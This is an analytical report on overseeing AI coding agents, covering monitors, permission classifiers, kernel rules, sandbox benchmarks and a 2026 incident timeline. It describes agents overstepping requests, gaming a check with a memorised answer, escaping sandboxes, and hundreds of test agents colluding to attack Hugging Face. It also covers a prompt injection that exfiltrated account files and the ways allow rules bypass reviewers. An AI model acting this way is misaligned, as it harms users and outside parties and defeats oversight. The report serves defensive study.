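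Text-only files can also have delayed effects, like the AGENTS.md file in which an instruction was planted in Bao and colleagues' trial. Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md, and the agent will load an injected instruction saved there each time it starts. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more material between sessions, and says checks at startup will need to become more common.

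A list of protected paths can't cover the project's own code, because changing that code is the agent's job. A developer will later run it, often outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that no sandbox with write access to a project can prevent harmful changes to its code. Copy-on-write at least keeps those changes away from programs outside the sandbox until somebody reviews them. Build scripts, test settings and package lists are worth reviewing first, because a small change there can start a program that appears nowhere else in the code.

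## Deciding whether a recorded command is acceptable

The command `git push --force` replaces a branch's history on a shared server with the agent's own version. A programmer who has just tidied up a private branch may want that, but on a branch that colleagues are using, the same command can destroy their work. The kernel would record the same program and arguments in both cases, so a person or another program still has to compare the command with what the user wanted.

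Anthropic gives two examples adapted from its internal log of incidents. One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent started deleting branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. An execution record would contain both commands but no sign of a problem, because the mistake was in how the agent interpreted the request.

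### Three possible judges

The user is the obvious judge, since nobody else knows for certain what the user wanted. Users do consider a command's purpose. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 67% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. But only 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves favorably in such answers, so the true figures are probably worse.

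Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be more careful than others when approving commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Only 20% of all the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most had no record to review later.

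Fixed rules don't depend on a person staying alert, but their author has to foresee each case and express it in terms the harness can check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used a classifier to estimate that built-in controls could cover 16.6% of the security rules people write in CLAUDE.md files, and human reviewers' labels suggested that this estimate was too high. For instance, enforcing "Never commit secrets" requires checking what is in a file, which no permission pattern does.

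A second model can read the user's request and the command together, as a person would, but its answers aren't always consistent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model classify ten deliberately difficult tools by what they could do, ten times each, and its answer changed between runs for five of them. The model classified ten clear tools the same way every time.

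Yan also compared the three judges in an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or require the participant's approval each time.

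| | Person decides everything | Model decides first | Person writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests shown to each person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group using rules did worst, mainly because participants rarely used the rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The difference between this group and the people who decided everything was statistically significant, but its difference from the model's group was not.

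The model did better than its group's 53.9%, because it flagged all seven excessive actions and the participants then approved 46% of them. By Yan's standard, the model judged better than the participants whether an action belonged to the task. But that standard is debatable, because someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may simply want the insurance. The money was also imaginary, so participants had little reason to be strict.

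### Linking an action to the request behind it

To judge a recorded action, it helps to know what led to it. AgentSight records an agent's conversation with its model as well as its system calls, and uses three signals to match them. The first is process descent, which links a program to the agent if the agent or one of its child processes started it. The second is closeness in time, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response. The third is matching arguments, such as a filename or web address that appears in the response and again in a later system call.

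In the illustrative test run, a Jest worker used curl to download an archive. Process descent would link curl to the agent, but closeness in time probably wouldn't, because a test run can take many seconds to reach that point. If the agent had just written the server's address into a test file, the address in curl's arguments would match the one in the model's response. If the address came from someone else's package, there might be no match, which would give a reviewer reason to look at the package.

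The three signals are good evidence of causation, especially when they agree. Zheng and colleagues overstate this when they claim that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", because two unrelated things can happen within half a second, and a scheduled job doesn't descend from the agent at all.

AgentSight then gives the matched events to a second model prompted to act as a security analyst. In one test, an agent had to download and build a C program. The agent followed the project's README to a web page containing a hidden prompt injection, then read `/etc/passwd`, Linux's list of user accounts, and sent it to another server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which a person could read in a few minutes. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

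The test covered only one attack, so it can't give a detection rate. Zheng and colleagues also don't report how often the second model flags ordinary work, and a model that flagged every session would have passed the same test. The analysis runs separately from the agent to avoid delaying it, so the data may be gone before the analysis explains the upload.

### A kernel rule for running tests before committing

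The kernel can stop an action in time if someone can express the rule precisely enough. Yusheng Zheng, who led the work on AgentSight, has since developed a system for this with other colleagues, described in *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They began by collecting 1,361 requirements from the instruction files of 64 popular projects. About 29% concerned a single event, such as never pushing to the main branch. Another 16% depended on several events, such as "run the tests before committing". No single system call breaks that rule, because whether a commit is acceptable depends on what happened before it.

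ActPlane is a rule engine built with eBPF. For a project written in the Go programming language, the rule about tests has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Whose actions it covers | Claude Code and anything that inherits its label |
| What it controls | Starting `git` with the argument `commit` |
| Exception | `go test` has succeeded since the last change to a Go source file |
| Effect | Kill the process |
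| Explanation | Run the tests before committing |

The exception is a time condition. Let *s* be the time at which `go test` last finished successfully, and *w* the time of the last change to a Go source file. A commit is acceptable only if

*s* > *w*

Suppose the agent edits a file at 10:00 and the tests pass at 10:02. The agent can commit at 10:03. If it edits the file again at 10:04, the condition no longer holds, and ActPlane will kill a commit at 10:05, even one made from inside a script. ActPlane updates the condition as each event happens, so it doesn't have to search a log. It uses the exit code, the number a program returns to the kernel when it finishes, to determine whether the tests succeeded. Zero normally means success.

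Labels determine whose actions a rule covers. As in AgentLoupe, they pass from a process to its children and through files. A process or file can carry several. Writing *L*(*p*) for the labels on a process and *L*(*f*) for those on a file, ActPlane makes two updates:

- when *p* reads *f*, *L*(*p*) becomes *L*(*p*) ∪ *L*(*f*)
- when *p* writes *f*, *L*(*f*) becomes *L*(*f*) ∪ *L*(*p*)

A second rule could use labels to protect `.env`, a file where many projects keep passwords. Any process that reads `.env` picks up its label, and so does any file that process then writes. If a labeled process tries to contact an outside server, ActPlane refuses the connection. Labels normally stay on, so in a long session they can spread until they restrict ordinary work.

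A rule can kill a process, block an operation, or just notify the agent. Blocking happens inside the kernel before the operation runs, leaving no gap in which another thread could change the arguments. Killing happens just after the operation, so it works better for stopping a program that has just started than for preventing a file from being deleted.

The agent usually has to write the rules, because an instruction like "run the tests" doesn't specify which command to use. Of the requirements that could in principle be checked against system activity or file contents, only 26% specified every command and path needed. The rest required knowledge of the project or the current task. Codex, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote rules for all 607 requirements that ActPlane can enforce, at about three cents per requirement.

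ActPlane lets an agent write its own rules, but those rules can only add restrictions. They can't weaken rules loaded before the agent started. The rules an agent writes during a session can help it avoid mistakes, but a compromised agent could write useless ones, so protection against a compromised agent has to come from the rules loaded beforehand.

### How ActPlane performed

Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules from 15 projects and had an agent produce five traces of realistic coding work for each, 190 in all. Two traces per rule followed it and three broke it, one directly in a tool call, one through a script, and one by hiding the forbidden action in a secondary file that an innocent-looking command then used. The tested agent continued from each trace for up to five steps so the experimenters could observe how it reacted.

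An evaluation compared ActPlane with three methods that work on tool calls: a model that reviewed each call, text pattern matching, and FIDES, which tracks how information moves between tools. A violation counted as handled correctly if the method intervened and the agent then tried to comply.

| Method | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant traces with a wrong intervention (of 76) |
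|---|---|---|
| Model reviewing each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three other methods detected between 34% and 40%. All four did about equally well when the agent broke a rule directly. The other three did much worse with scripts, and detected almost nothing when the forbidden action was in a secondary file. Two-thirds of the violations in the test were indirect, which favours ActPlane. Testing indirect violations is reasonable, because even an ordinary `npm test` does most of its work indirectly, but the gap would be smaller for an agent that mostly ran simple commands.

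Without the explanations, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of the violations, but the number handled correctly fell from 86 to 27. Most of that drop came from how the agent reacted rather than from missed violations. An agent that receives only a generic error has to guess what it did wrong. About two-thirds of the clauses in the full set of 607 translated rules only notify the agent, so they have no effect if the notice never arrives.

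ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 compliant traces. Some of these interventions may have been only warnings, since the scoring counted those too. In 17 of the 18, the translating model had written a rule too broadly. Zheng and colleagues also let that model revise each rule that had missed a violation, using evidence from the miss, and the revised rules caught 26 of the 28 missed violations. But they report the revised rules' results only for the violations. Broader rules catch more violations but also tend to cause more false alarms, so the revised rules should have been tested on the compliant traces as well.

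A language model did the scoring. The researchers checked the cases it marked as doubtful and 50 others chosen at random, and agreed with its score in every case. They also repeated the comparison with a different model as agent, reviewer and scorer, and ActPlane again came first.

The checks add little delay. With 32 rules loaded, replaying a recorded agent session took 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the increase was at most 8.4%. No rule fired in any of these runs, so the figures don't include the time needed to handle a violation.

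A separate safety benchmark has 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, each asking for something with a harmful side effect, such as leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. Before the agent began each task, a model read the task's description and wrote rules for it. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped the harmful operation in 78 of those (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it.

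The result is weaker evidence about unexpected harms, because the descriptions themselves asked for the harmful act, so the model that wrote the rules often knew exactly what to forbid. It would have no such warning of a prompt injection halfway through an ordinary task. Most of the harms that ActPlane missed, such as an offensive chat message or a change inside a database server, left nothing for its rules to match.

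### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides in place of the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every subscription plan by November 2026. Claude Code allows tools that read and search files without running the classifier. It does the same for edits inside the project, because the user can review those with git. The classifier judges shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and other actions that could do real harm.

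Allow rules could let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier, so when auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends rules that would let arbitrary code run, such as one that permits every Python command. Anthropic admits that its list of these rules is bound to be incomplete.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's bare tool calls, and instructions that list more than twenty kinds of action to block, with some exceptions. Users can add the servers and code repositories they trust. Anything the agent chooses to do on its own counts as unauthorised unless the user has asked for it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

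The decision has two stages. First, the classifier gives a yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, it processes the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested this with its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
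| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes. With only 52 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

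Knowing exactly what a command does isn't enough to judge whether the user wanted it. When Anthropic examined the classifier's misses, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but hasn't found a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

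Even a 0.4% false alarm rate matters, because harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five in six of the actions it stopped would be harmless. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, about a third would be. The agent therefore needs a way to continue after the classifier stops an action.

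When the classifier refuses a command, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user. If no user is present, it shuts the agent down.

Auto mode is meant mainly for people who would otherwise turn permission prompts off. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request, and says it shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

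### Codex's Guardian

OpenAI's Codex also has a model that can stand in for the user, named Guardian in the source code and auto-review in the documentation. Barbaste and colleagues describe Codex's combination of fixed rules, model reviewer and operating-system sandbox as the fullest safety design among the eleven harnesses they studied. Codex runs most commands inside the sandbox without any review. Guardian judges requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, for example to run a command outside it, contact a blocked server or edit a file outside the permitted folders.

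Reviewing only the actions that don't stay inside the sandbox greatly reduces the number of decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to an automatic reviewer called Guardian, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

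OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* explains that Guardian receives the exact request and a shortened transcript of the session. The transcript usually includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their output. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. Guardian can also make read-only lookups, though it rarely does.

Guardian returns a decision and the reasons for it. According to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's account, the reply also contains a risk score and a risk level, and Codex refuses the action if Guardian doesn't respond in time. Refusing is safer than allowing an action that hasn't been reviewed. Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't mean the action was unsafe, so the agent need not abandon a good plan.

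After a real refusal, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. It ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action. Guardian then reviews the action again, with the user's approval included in its input, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action.

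OpenAI's published error rates for Guardian come mostly from artificial cases. Guardian missed 9.7% of the cases in which an agent overstepped its task. It missed only 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files, but 9.8% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say it mostly allowed these extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Guardian approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about 0.9%. None of these figures is directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real incidents.

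Guardian's main limitation is that it doesn't review actions inside the sandbox. An agent could delete an afternoon's unsaved changes in the project folder without any review. OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewer has to work with a well-designed sandbox. In OpenAI's own configuration, employees can't switch the sandbox off.

OpenAI also recommends narrow allow rules to reduce the number of reviews, and gives `pnpm run lint` as a good example. But pnpm, like npm, runs whatever the project's settings list under that name. Codex runs matching commands outside the sandbox, so the rule would exempt a changeable set of programs from both the sandbox and Guardian. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules for package managers' run commands, which seems the better choice.

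### The exact action and the agent's account of it

Both reviewers receive the exact command, so neither has to rely on a description of it. One reviewer also receives more of the agent's own account than the other.

| Material | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | Yes | Yes |
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Output of earlier tools | No | Yes, where relevant |
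| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

An agent's explanation of a command can be wrong without being deceptive. Suppose the agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy and says it will clear the test data. A reviewer who relies on that statement will repeat the mistake, while one who sees only the command and the user's messages is more likely to ask whether the user ever mentioned this database.

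Leaving out the context also makes some commands harder to judge. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never gave that number, Claude Code's classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Guardian could check the list. Anthropic accepts this limitation because tool output is also where prompt injections come from.

OpenAI withholds at least one part of the agent's account from Guardian. When Codex asks to repeat a command that the sandbox has blocked, Guardian receives the actual reason for the block. Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, a developer's note from March 2026, specifies that the agent's own justification should not replace that reason.

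Even the exact text of a command may not show what it will do. For `npm test`, both reviewers would see only those two words and whatever else the session had revealed about the project. Anthropic instructs its classifier to consider the contents of any script the agent wrote earlier, which helps when the agent wrote the tests. It doesn't help with code in a downloaded package, because that code never appears in the agent's tool calls.

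A reviewer could get this information from a supervisor like Sandlock's, which pauses each program before it starts. The reviewer would have to be fast, since one test run can start ten programs, and the model judge that Li tested alongside ShellPlan took about six seconds per task. Kernel rules like ActPlane's take microseconds, so they could check every program and leave only the doubtful ones to a model.

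## What sandboxing costs in completed work and interruptions

A sandbox limits the harm that actions inside it can do, so fewer actions need to be judged. But it can also block actions the task requires. Checkmarx's researchers doubted that a properly sandboxed coding agent could still be helpful, but they had no measurements to support that view. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) has since tested twelve agents with and without restrictions.

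### How Boundary-Bench works

Their software, Boundary-Bench, adds security restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing test for coding agents. The 89 tasks include compiling a program, repairing a git repository and setting up a web server. Twelve models each attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and the other four in a harness called Terminus-2.

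At the first level, called control, the agent runs as root, the Linux administrator account, and can use the whole network and change any file. At the second level, non-root, it runs as an ordinary user and can't regain administrator rights. The third level, NIST-derived high, is named after the US standards agency whose catalogue of security controls inspired it. It keeps the second level's limit and adds three more:

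- network traffic has to pass through a proxy that allows 205 domains, mostly package registries and other services for developers
- almost all folders outside the agent's workspace are read-only
- programs can't gain extra rights in any of the usual ways

The agent learns about these limits only through ordinary errors, such as a web request that returns "403" or a file it can't write. Child processes inherit the limits, and the software tests every restriction before the agent starts.

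### Success and cost at each level

Costs in the table are for one attempt at all 89 tasks.

| Model | Success: control | Success: non-root | Success: strictest | Cost: control | Cost: non-root | Cost: strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $46 | $50 | $59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | $25 | $29 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13 | $14 | $15 |
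| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $114 | $136 | $138 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | $123 | $147 | $164 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | $316 | $318 | $375 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215 | $213 | $290 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $25 | $32 | $37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | $30 | $36 | $39 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | $20 | $30 | $27 |
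| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | $19 | $35 | $26 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46 | $82 | $123 |

(Anthropic's safety system passed about 30% of Claude Fable 5's requests to Opus 4.8.)

Every model succeeded less often and cost more under the strictest policy than in the control condition. The average success rate fell from 73.7% to 59.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%, compared with 16% to 47% for the other eleven models. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%.

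About half of the drop in success reflected problems with the tasks and checks more than the agents' ability to work in a sandbox. Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy, mostly because they told the agent to put files in a folder that was now read-only. Five of the test's checks were too narrow, for example looking for a program only in the usual system folders. On the other 82 tasks, with those checks corrected, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, so the agents kept about nine in ten of their successes. In Li's quite different test, ShellPlan, which refuses commands it can't analyse, cut the number of harmless tasks completed from 93 to 74.

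Checkmarx's doubt therefore looks too strong, at least for a sandbox that still lets the agent download packages. The choice of harness can affect the success rate more than the sandbox does. Davidovich and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, run without any restrictions, had a success rate of 71.9% in Codex but 34.5% in Grok Build. That difference is about twice the loss that the strictest policy caused in Codex.

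### Which restriction did the most harm

Losing root accounts for about 12 of the 14 points that the average model lost over all 89 tasks, and for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost on the 82 solvable ones. Four models scored slightly higher under the strictest policy than under non-root, but with only three attempts per task this could easily be chance.

The order of the levels affects this comparison. The researchers added the network and file limits together, after removing root access, so their results don't show what effect either limit would have alone. An ordinary user already can't write to most system folders, so the file limits had less left to block.

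Many developers already run their agents as ordinary users, so the second step better estimates what they would lose by adding a sandbox, which was only about two points on average. However, the benchmark used a generous list of 205 allowed domains from Claude Code's web version. Claude Code's sandbox on a user's own machine starts with an empty list, and OpenAI turns the network off by default in Codex's local sandbox. An agent that kept either default, with nobody to approve exceptions, would presumably lose more.

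A developer can predict much of the loss before giving a task to an agent. Terminal-Bench comes with a model solution for each task, and 50 of these solutions still worked under the strictest policy. On those tasks, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, and costs rose by 14%. On the 32 tasks that could be solved only by a different method, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs were 2.6 times as high. Running a project's usual build and tests inside the sandbox first should reveal many of the same problems.

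### How the agents reacted to refusals

On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs in which the agent gave up early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

Most restricted agents looked for another way to complete their task. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna attempted one of two tasks, and attributed almost all the extra cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. The typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

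Grok's large bill came partly from the seven impossible tasks, which cost it about $1 in the control condition and $48 under the strictest policy. That difference is 60% of its total increase. An agent that knew the limits might have stopped sooner. Claude Code's sandbox gives some of this information by naming a blocked server in the command's result, and in the ActPlane experiment, agents complied after many more violations when they were given explanations. Boundary-Bench may therefore overstate the cost of a sandbox that explains its refusals.

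The number of refusals is a poor guide to which restriction does the most harm. Under the strictest policy, the researchers counted 5,800 refusals, and 90.5% of them were network refusals. Yet the non-root level caused most of the drop in task success with only 482 refusals, all for lack of privileges. A run that hit the network limit had 10.5 network refusals on average, partly because package installers retry automatically.

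Two tasks show why it's worth checking how an agent got its result. In one, the agents had to install a statistics package and estimate some values. They nearly always got the values right, but each agent put the package where only its own script could find it, so the check failed in a new session. In the other, the agent had to download a dataset and count its tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The sandbox blocked the download, but 13 runs passed the official check anyway by submitting the exact expected number, which the model may have memorised. A network log would have shown that the download never succeeded.

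The persistence that makes an agent useful in a sandbox can also lead it to test the boundary. Anthropic reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Boundary-Bench measures only the downsides of its restrictions, not how well they would prevent such escapes. The results also come from a single benchmark, and the researchers' company, Accomplish AI, paid for the work.

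### What the 84% figure measures

The benchmark ran without a person present, so it couldn't measure interruptions. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use. At that rate, 50 prompts would become eight.

Sandboxing reduces interruptions because Claude Code generally doesn't ask about actions inside the boundary. Without a sandbox, a command such as `npm test` could change any file the user can change, so Claude Code asks first. With the sandbox in auto-allow mode, the command starts without a prompt, and the operating system limits what it and its child processes can reach. Claude Code still asks in some cases, such as when a command needs an unapproved server, has to run outside the sandbox, or would delete a critical folder inside it.

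The 84% reduction in permission prompts measures convenience rather than safety. Claude Code also has a sandbox mode that keeps the normal prompts and sets the same limits on files and the network, so it protects the user equally well without reducing prompts. Turning off permission prompts without using a sandbox reduces them even further but gives the user no protection.

Fewer prompts could still help safety indirectly. In Anthropic's study with planted commands, testers refused fewer of those commands as they saw more prompts, so a person who sees only eight prompts might pay more attention to each. Nobody appears to have tested this. The 84% is Anthropic's own figure, published to introduce the feature, and the company doesn't explain how many people it covers or what work they were doing.

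Sandboxed agents can still interrupt users often. In OpenAI's sample of Codex actions, about one in 14 had to leave the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues say each would have interrupted the user if a person had been approving them. These actions are often ordinary, such as a web request or a short script. Some frustrated users respond by switching the sandbox off or allowing every command that begins with "python", which can leave them unprotected.

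### The work of maintaining a sandbox

The 84% reduction in prompts is consistent with Anthropic's description of sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure the sandbox's boundary first.

Anthropic's current documentation gives examples of problems users may have to work around. Tools that manage servers may need permission to write outside the project. Plain `ssh`, which logs in to other machines, and most database drivers can't get through the proxy. On recent versions of Ubuntu, a common form of Linux, the user may have to add a security profile before the sandbox can start.

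Users can save effort by letting a tool that works poorly in the sandbox run outside it, but this can be risky. For example, Docker Compose starts containers according to a file in the project. If the user exempts Docker Compose, Claude can write that file and then run Docker Compose with the user's full access.

Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. If an allow rule matches the command, Claude Code approves the rerun without a dialog. A rule for `curl`, perhaps written to avoid dialogs, can therefore let curl contact any server. This resembles the problem Li found in Codex, although Claude Code tries the command inside the sandbox first. A strict setting disables these reruns and seems the better choice for anyone who relies on the sandbox for security.

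### Anthropic's choice for each product

Anthropic uses a different type of sandbox for each of its three main agent products, depending on what the agent needs to access and how well its users can judge a command.

| Product | Sandbox | Reason for the choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai (chat, with the ability to run code) | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session | Keeps code away from Anthropic's systems and other customers | No access to files on the user's computer |
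| Claude Code | Process sandbox on the user's machine | Starts quickly and lets the agent use the user's project and tools | Depends on users who understand shell commands |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine with only the folders the user selects | Gives office workers a fixed boundary, so they don't have to judge commands | Slower to start, and opaque to the company's security software |

Cowork first used the strongest isolation, running the agent itself inside the virtual machine, but the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out and kept the code that the agent runs inside the virtual machine. The agent can now help the user fix a fault, and the virtual machine still limits what the code can reach. Users can also let Cowork read and write files in a folder but not delete them, a useful compromise for office documents.

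Anthropic recommends established sandbox software over custom components. In the failures it has described, its virtual machines and gVisor kept working, but the proxy Anthropic wrote itself let files out through an approved domain.

### Default settings in current coding agents

These benefits depend on the sandbox being on. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. The code editor Zed also sandboxes its built-in agent's terminal by default. In May 2026, Cursor's *Terminal* described the same default for its editor, but by August Cursor had made the default depend on the "Run Mode" the user selects. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on.

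| Agent | On by default | macOS | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Yes | Yes, with extra packages | Only through WSL2 |
| Codex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor | Depends on Run Mode | Yes | Yes, with a recent kernel | Only through WSL2 |
| Zed | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an extra package | Only through WSL |

(WSL, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, runs Linux programs on Windows. WSL2 is its second version.)

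Windows support differs because macOS and Linux either include suitable tools for confining a program or make them easy to install. OpenAI found that none of the isolation features in Windows met its needs, so it built its own sandbox. One of those features, AppContainer, suits programs whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent's needs usually aren't.

The products also respond differently when the sandbox can't start. Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed the `failIfUnavailable` setting. Someone who turned the sandbox on could therefore be working without it, so refusing to start would be a safer default. On Linux, if the usual sandbox program is missing, Codex shows a warning and tries a bundled copy.

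Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that before version 0.150.0, Codex's sandbox on Linux and Windows let commands reach files whose permissions it couldn't determine. It now blocks that access. In August 2026, Codex also retired a policy that asked users about commands even inside the sandbox, so users who want those questions now have to write rules for particular commands.

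Even a sandbox that is on by default doesn't eliminate every approval dialog. When Zed's agent asks to go beyond the sandbox's limits, the dialog lists the permissions requested and a reason. The permissions are specific, but the agent writes the reason itself. Zed never lets the agent request write access to `.git`, which keeps the agent away from git's hooks. Cursor's *Run Modes* notes that some commands need full system access and bypass its sandbox.

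None of the four products appears to give the user a record of every process a command started. Codex comes closest, since OpenAI says it can export logs of users' prompts, approval decisions and tool results. For `npm test`, such a log would contain the command and its output, but not necessarily the ten processes the command started. A user who wants a record of those has to add a separate recorder such as AgentSight, which increased completion times by only about 3% in its developers' tests.

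## How long unauthorised agent actions went unnoticed in 2026

A user can easily record an agent's processes, but someone has to read the record soon enough to act on it. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers while OpenAI was recording the agents' work. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with one of the intrusions and about eight weeks to find the other.

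OpenAI was testing the agents internally in both cases, so neither incident shows how often customers' coding agents take unauthorised actions. The incidents are still the best public evidence of how long a well-equipped company can take to notice them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running two of its models through ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes with no internet access. Instead, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal server meant for installing software, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

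Those counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the attack. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August.

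| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this at around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the software server and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | A second alert led responders to rebuild the server |
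| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again after OpenAI resumed the tests | No reported response |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | A third alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face |

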